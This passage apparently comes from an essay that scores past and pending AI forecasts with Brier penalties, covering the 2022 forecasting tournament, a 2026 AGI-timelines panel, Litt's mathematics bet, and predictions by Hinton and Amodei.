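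Predictions that follow the rule can still be a biased sample. Several famous predictions about AI follow it, but people remember them partly because of how they turned out, just as they remember Rutherford's "moonshine" remark. A tournament provides better evidence because its organizers wrote the questions before anyone knew the answers.

### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, 169 people took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. Some were experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. The others were *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate forecasting. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 38 of the questions had answers by mid-2025.

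Both groups underestimated AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to four results that AI systems later achieved. Three were scores on the standard tests MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which came in July 2025. The Brier penalties in the table follow from those probabilities.

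| Result | Superforecasters | Experts | Superforecasters' penalty | Experts' penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 0.82 | 0.58 |

Giving every result a 50% chance would have scored 0.25, but that comparison is slightly unfair. Nobody could have named these exact results in 2022, because the scorer defines each one by what happened, for example "at least the score that models reached". Even a forecaster with exactly the right beliefs will sometimes give such a result 10% and sometimes 90%. If *u* is the probability they give, every value of *u* from 0 to 1 is equally likely, so their average penalty is

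∫₀¹ (1 − *u*)² d*u* = 1/3

Both groups did much worse than that, especially the superforecasters.

How strongly these four results count against the superforecasters depends on how closely the results were linked. If the superforecasters' probabilities were right and the results were independent, the chance of all four would be about 1 in 32,000. But the same advances in language models helped with all of them. If the olympiad gold guaranteed the other three, the chance would be 2.3%, or about 1 in 43. The true figure is somewhere in between, so the superforecasters were probably too skeptical, but the evidence is weaker than four independent misses would be.

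These were also errors about timing. Someone who gave a 2.3% chance of gold by July 2025 could have given a 95% chance by 2050, so we can't use these scores to judge people who say "never".

The superforecasters expected slower progress than the experts in both AI and climate technology, which hurt their scores on AI and helped them on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tons that year, while the median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. These results suggest that the experts' better understanding of AI wasn't the only reason they scored higher on it.

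Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Looking only at the four AI results therefore makes the superforecasters seem worse than they were, just as scoring only the products that failed early made Penny look better than Hannah. Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat an algorithm that always predicted no change. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. A crude skeptic can do well on such questions and still be badly wrong about AI.

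In an earlier experiment, from 2021 to 2023, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of AI test scores. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, both experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on tests such as MATH. By the second year, machine learning researchers had become better calibrated, while superforecasters' predictions were still too low. Two sets of forecasts with the same error are stronger evidence of underestimation than one, though these two overlap in time and both include MATH.

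In the tournament, people's accuracy on these short-term questions by 2025 had almost no correlation with the risks they saw by 2100, so it doesn't show whose long-term views to trust.

Its next large group of questions will be settled in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the superforecasters' penalty will be 0.98 and the experts' 0.83. If he doesn't, both will be below 0.01, so the groups' penalties will differ much more if he affirms it.

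### The later panel

Superforecasters are no longer more skeptical than experts about when AGI will arrive. Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the institute surveyed a different panel that includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a strong professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mostly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. A strong professional was defined as one who is better than 90% of the people in that job.

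The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a panel's separate forecasts of whether AGI will arrive and when. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date is 2050. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

A reader could easily take this to mean that experts see a 50% chance of AGI by 2050. But the dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, so the overall chance is lower:

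| By | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057, assuming it rises steadily between 2050 and 2065. These figures are approximate because they combine medians from two questions. The remaining 20% includes both "after 2100" and "never", and the survey doesn't show how the experts would divide it.

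The panel also forecast the length of the longest software tasks that an AI model would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. METR, an organization that tests AI models, estimates this length in terms of how long the tasks take a human expert. When the survey opened, the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR reported an estimate of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

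The public's median was already too low, because a record can't go down. The experts' median allowed for only 18 more minutes of improvement in over seven months. Developers have released stronger models since then, so all three medians will probably prove too low.

### Litt's bet

In March 2025 Litt bet Tamay Besiroglu, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, that by 2030 AI would not be able to write number theory papers on its own that match the quality of those in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal. Under the terms in Besiroglu (2025), *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper*, the deadline is March 2030, and the AI can use at most $100,000 of computation per paper and can't receive detailed mathematical guidance. Litt is the judge.

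Under the bet's terms, Litt would win $250 or lose $750, so he could expect to profit only if the chance of such papers by the deadline was below 25%. Like Marcus's bet with Brundage, this gives only an upper limit on his probability, though he called such a paper "quite unlikely" at the time. On the most generous reading, 25%, his Brier penalty would be 0.56 if AI met the standard in time and 0.06 if it didn't.

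Litt never claimed that AI would be permanently incapable of such work. He told Be Giant, in *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*, that during the discussion that led to the bet he had expected AI to do high-quality mathematical research within a couple of decades. In a February 2026 post, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026), he doubted that any "mystical aspect" of mathematics was beyond the reach of models and wrote that he now expected to lose the bet.

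He conceded in early August, more than three years early, after OpenAI announced that a new model had produced significant results on ten open problems. But he told Be Giant that the event "still has not happened" and that he expected it very soon. The concession settles who pays, but a scorer should still record the forecast as open.

Two famous results came close to meeting the terms of the bet. An OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture in May 2026, and the mathematician Timothy Gowers said he would have accepted the work for the *Annals* "without any hesitation" if a person had submitted it, according to The Decoder. But the conjecture is about distances between points in a plane, and the bet is about number theory. The second result, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, is in the right field, but an expert guided it. Some of the single-prompt results that OpenAI released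 in October might qualify if Litt were willing to judge them.

Litt says he had assumed that a model able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them. That assumption was wrong, so the restriction to number theory matters more than he probably expected.

Suppose that AI does meet the standard by March 2030. One such outcome couldn't prove that Litt's forecast was badly calibrated, but it would be some evidence. To see how much, compare two possibilities: either the events that he calls 25% likely happen 25% of the time, or he is too skeptical and they happen 60% of the time. If we began by thinking the two equally likely, one such event would raise the probability that he is too skeptical to

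0.6 / (0.6 + 0.25) = 71%

If we initially thought there was a 20% chance that the forecaster was too skeptical, that probability would rise to 38%. We would learn much more from ten independent forecasts of 25%. If he were well calibrated, six or more of the ten events would happen only about 2% of the time.

His own explanation is better evidence than the outcome because it identifies a mistake in his reasoning, which a single Brier score can't do. In February he wrote that he had misjudged what existing models could do, and that this showed more in the mood of his comments than in their content. In August he added that he had expected models to need more of the skills that human mathematicians use. The models still lacked many of those skills but made up for it with superhuman abilities in other areas.

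A scorer should also give Litt credit for changing his mind quickly. Suppose his probability was 25% for the first 11 months, 60% for the next six and 97% from then until March 2030. (The last two figures are guesses based on what he said.) If AI meets the standard, his average penalty over the five years will be 0.12, compared with 0.56 if he had stayed at 25%. If it doesn't, the average will be 0.72, so becoming so confident was a real risk. In September 2026, Litt wrote in *A beginning for mathematics* that AI was "autonomously resolving major open questions" and that he expected the trend to last another year.

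In 2022 Besiroglu and another researcher, Matthew Barnett, offered to take the skeptical side of a bet. They would win if AI reached no more than one of several milestones by 2030, including 90% on MATH and a gold medal at the mathematics olympiad. According to Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, they wanted odds of 3:1 in their favor. If that means they would win three dollars for each dollar they risked, they needed only a 25% chance of winning to break even, so the offer didn't show much skepticism.

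Traders on the prediction site Manifold gave them about a 2% chance of winning. One of the two admitted there that their timelines "were simply too long" and that just extending past trends would have shown they should expect to lose.

### Hinton on radiologists

Optimists have also missed deadlines. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later shared the Turing Award with LeCun, said in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, but added that it might take ten.

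By the end of 2021, AI had matched or beaten radiologists in some studies of narrow tasks, such as finding breast cancer in mammograms. But no system could do the whole job, which also includes advising other doctors, talking to patients and carrying out some procedures. It makes sense to judge Hinton's forecast by the whole job, since he concluded that nobody should train for the profession, and by that standard he was wrong.

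Hinton gave no probability, so his score depends on what "completely obvious" means. If it means 95%, the penalty for the five-year forecast is 0.90. If "it might be ten" means he was only 60% sure of five years, the penalty is 0.36. His forecast about the profession was wrong even with the longer deadline, because hospitals still employed radiologists to read scans when the ten years ended in 2026.

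In 2025 Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly in 2016, had meant only the analysis of images, and was wrong about the timing but not the direction. The narrower claim is more defensible, but it doesn't support his advice to stop training radiologists. A medical student who avoided radiology because of that advice would have passed up a profession that still needed people a decade later.

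### Amodei on code

On March 10, 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at the Council on Foreign Relations that he thought AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months, and that it "may" be writing essentially all of it within twelve months. The word "may" makes the second forecast hard to score, but the first had a clear deadline of September 10, 2025.

Amodei didn't say whose code he meant, but he was discussing programming in general and what it would mean for jobs, so the natural reading is code everywhere. Fortune (2026) reported in January 2026 that AI was writing about 20% to 40% of the code at most other businesses. On that reading he was clearly wrong, since even after four extra months, the share was less than half of what he had predicted.

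Read more narrowly, the prediction covers only Anthropic's own code. Fortune judged it largely true on that reading because the company had said that Claude wrote almost all of Claude Cowork, but that is only one product. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) puts Claude's share of code added to the company's codebase at more than 80% in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports that Claude's share of code contributions passed 90% in September.

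So even at Anthropic, the prediction probably came true eight to twelve months late. The growth was still remarkable, and anyone who had dismissed the idea in early 2025 was wrong about the trend. But Amodei was forecasting only six months ahead, so Mullins's allowance of 30% of the forecast period would have given him less than two extra months.

In a later interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei said that the technology had progressed about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two here and there". A two-year error is small for a twenty-year forecast, but it is four times the length of a six-month forecast.

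Under the cut-off CRPS, whether Amodei or a skeptic scores better depends on the horizon. If we treat Amodei as certain of September 2025 and assume that Anthropic reached 90% in September 2026, his penalty is one year. A skeptic who said Anthropic would never reach 90% has a penalty of only about a quarter of a year at the end of 2026. The two tie in September 2027, and Amodei scores better after that.

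A 90% share also doesn't mean that AI has taken over 90% of programmers' work. If an engineer writes as much code as before and Claude adds nine times that amount, Claude's share is 90%. Europa Press reports that Anthropic's daily code output per engineer in the third quarter of 2026 was over 45 times the 2024 average, which means much of the change came from producing more code. A forecast about jobs would need a different measure, such as the number of programmers that companies employ.

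### Forecasts still open

Some of today's disputed forecasts can be scored within about two years. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a November 2026 debate published by Dwarkesh Patel, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that yields AI better than any human expert. An *intelligence explosion* is very rapid progress caused by AI improving AI. His median date for full automation was 2040.

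The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's group, expects much faster progress. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, also from November 2026, gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. All its authors think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown.

Erdil is a skeptic only compared with people like these. His 20% probability for the end of 2028 is as high as the overall chance of AGI by 2039 implied by the expert panel's answers, although the definitions differ.

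We score the forecasts together on whether AI beats top human experts at virtually all tasks by the end of 2028. Erdil's 20% is only roughly a forecast of this event, since AI might get there without an intelligence explosion. The AI Futures Project's figures of 35% to 65% are for a year earlier, so its probabilities for the end of 2028 must be at least that high. The table uses those minimums and adds someone who says "never".

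| Forecast | Penalty if it happens by the end of 2028 | Penalty if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Never: 0% | 1.00 | 0 |
| Erdil: 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| AI Futures Project, low end: 35% | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| AI Futures Project, high end: 65% | 0.12 | 0.42 |

If the event doesn't happen, a forecast of "never" (0%) will have the best Brier score, but it will beat Erdil's 20% by only 0.04. If the event does happen, "never" will score worse than Erdil's forecast by 0.36. Erdil's forecast has a better expected score than the group's high estimate of 65% if the true chance is below 42.5%, the midpoint between the two. It has a better expected score than the group's low estimate of 35% if the true chance is below 27.5%.

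Higher probabilities for the end of 2028 would improve the AI Futures Project's scores if the event happens and worsen them if it doesn't. The group could remove the guesswork by publishing a probability for that date.

If AI reaches the standard in the middle of 2028, the AI Futures Project's forecast for the end of 2027 would already have received a penalty of 0.12 to 0.42 because the event hadn't happened in time. Erdil would then receive a penalty of 0.64 at the end of 2028 for giving the event too low a probability. Both sides might claim to have been nearly right, but the AI Futures Project would have the better case, since it expected such AI much sooner than Erdil did.

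The forecast about replacing AI researchers is conditional on there being no substantial deliberate slowdown, so a scorer should void it if one occurs. The forecasters have to say in advance what would count as one, so that optimists can't cancel the forecast because regulators delayed a single model by three months.

Erdil's median of 2040 will still be open at the end of 2028 unless full automation arrives very early.
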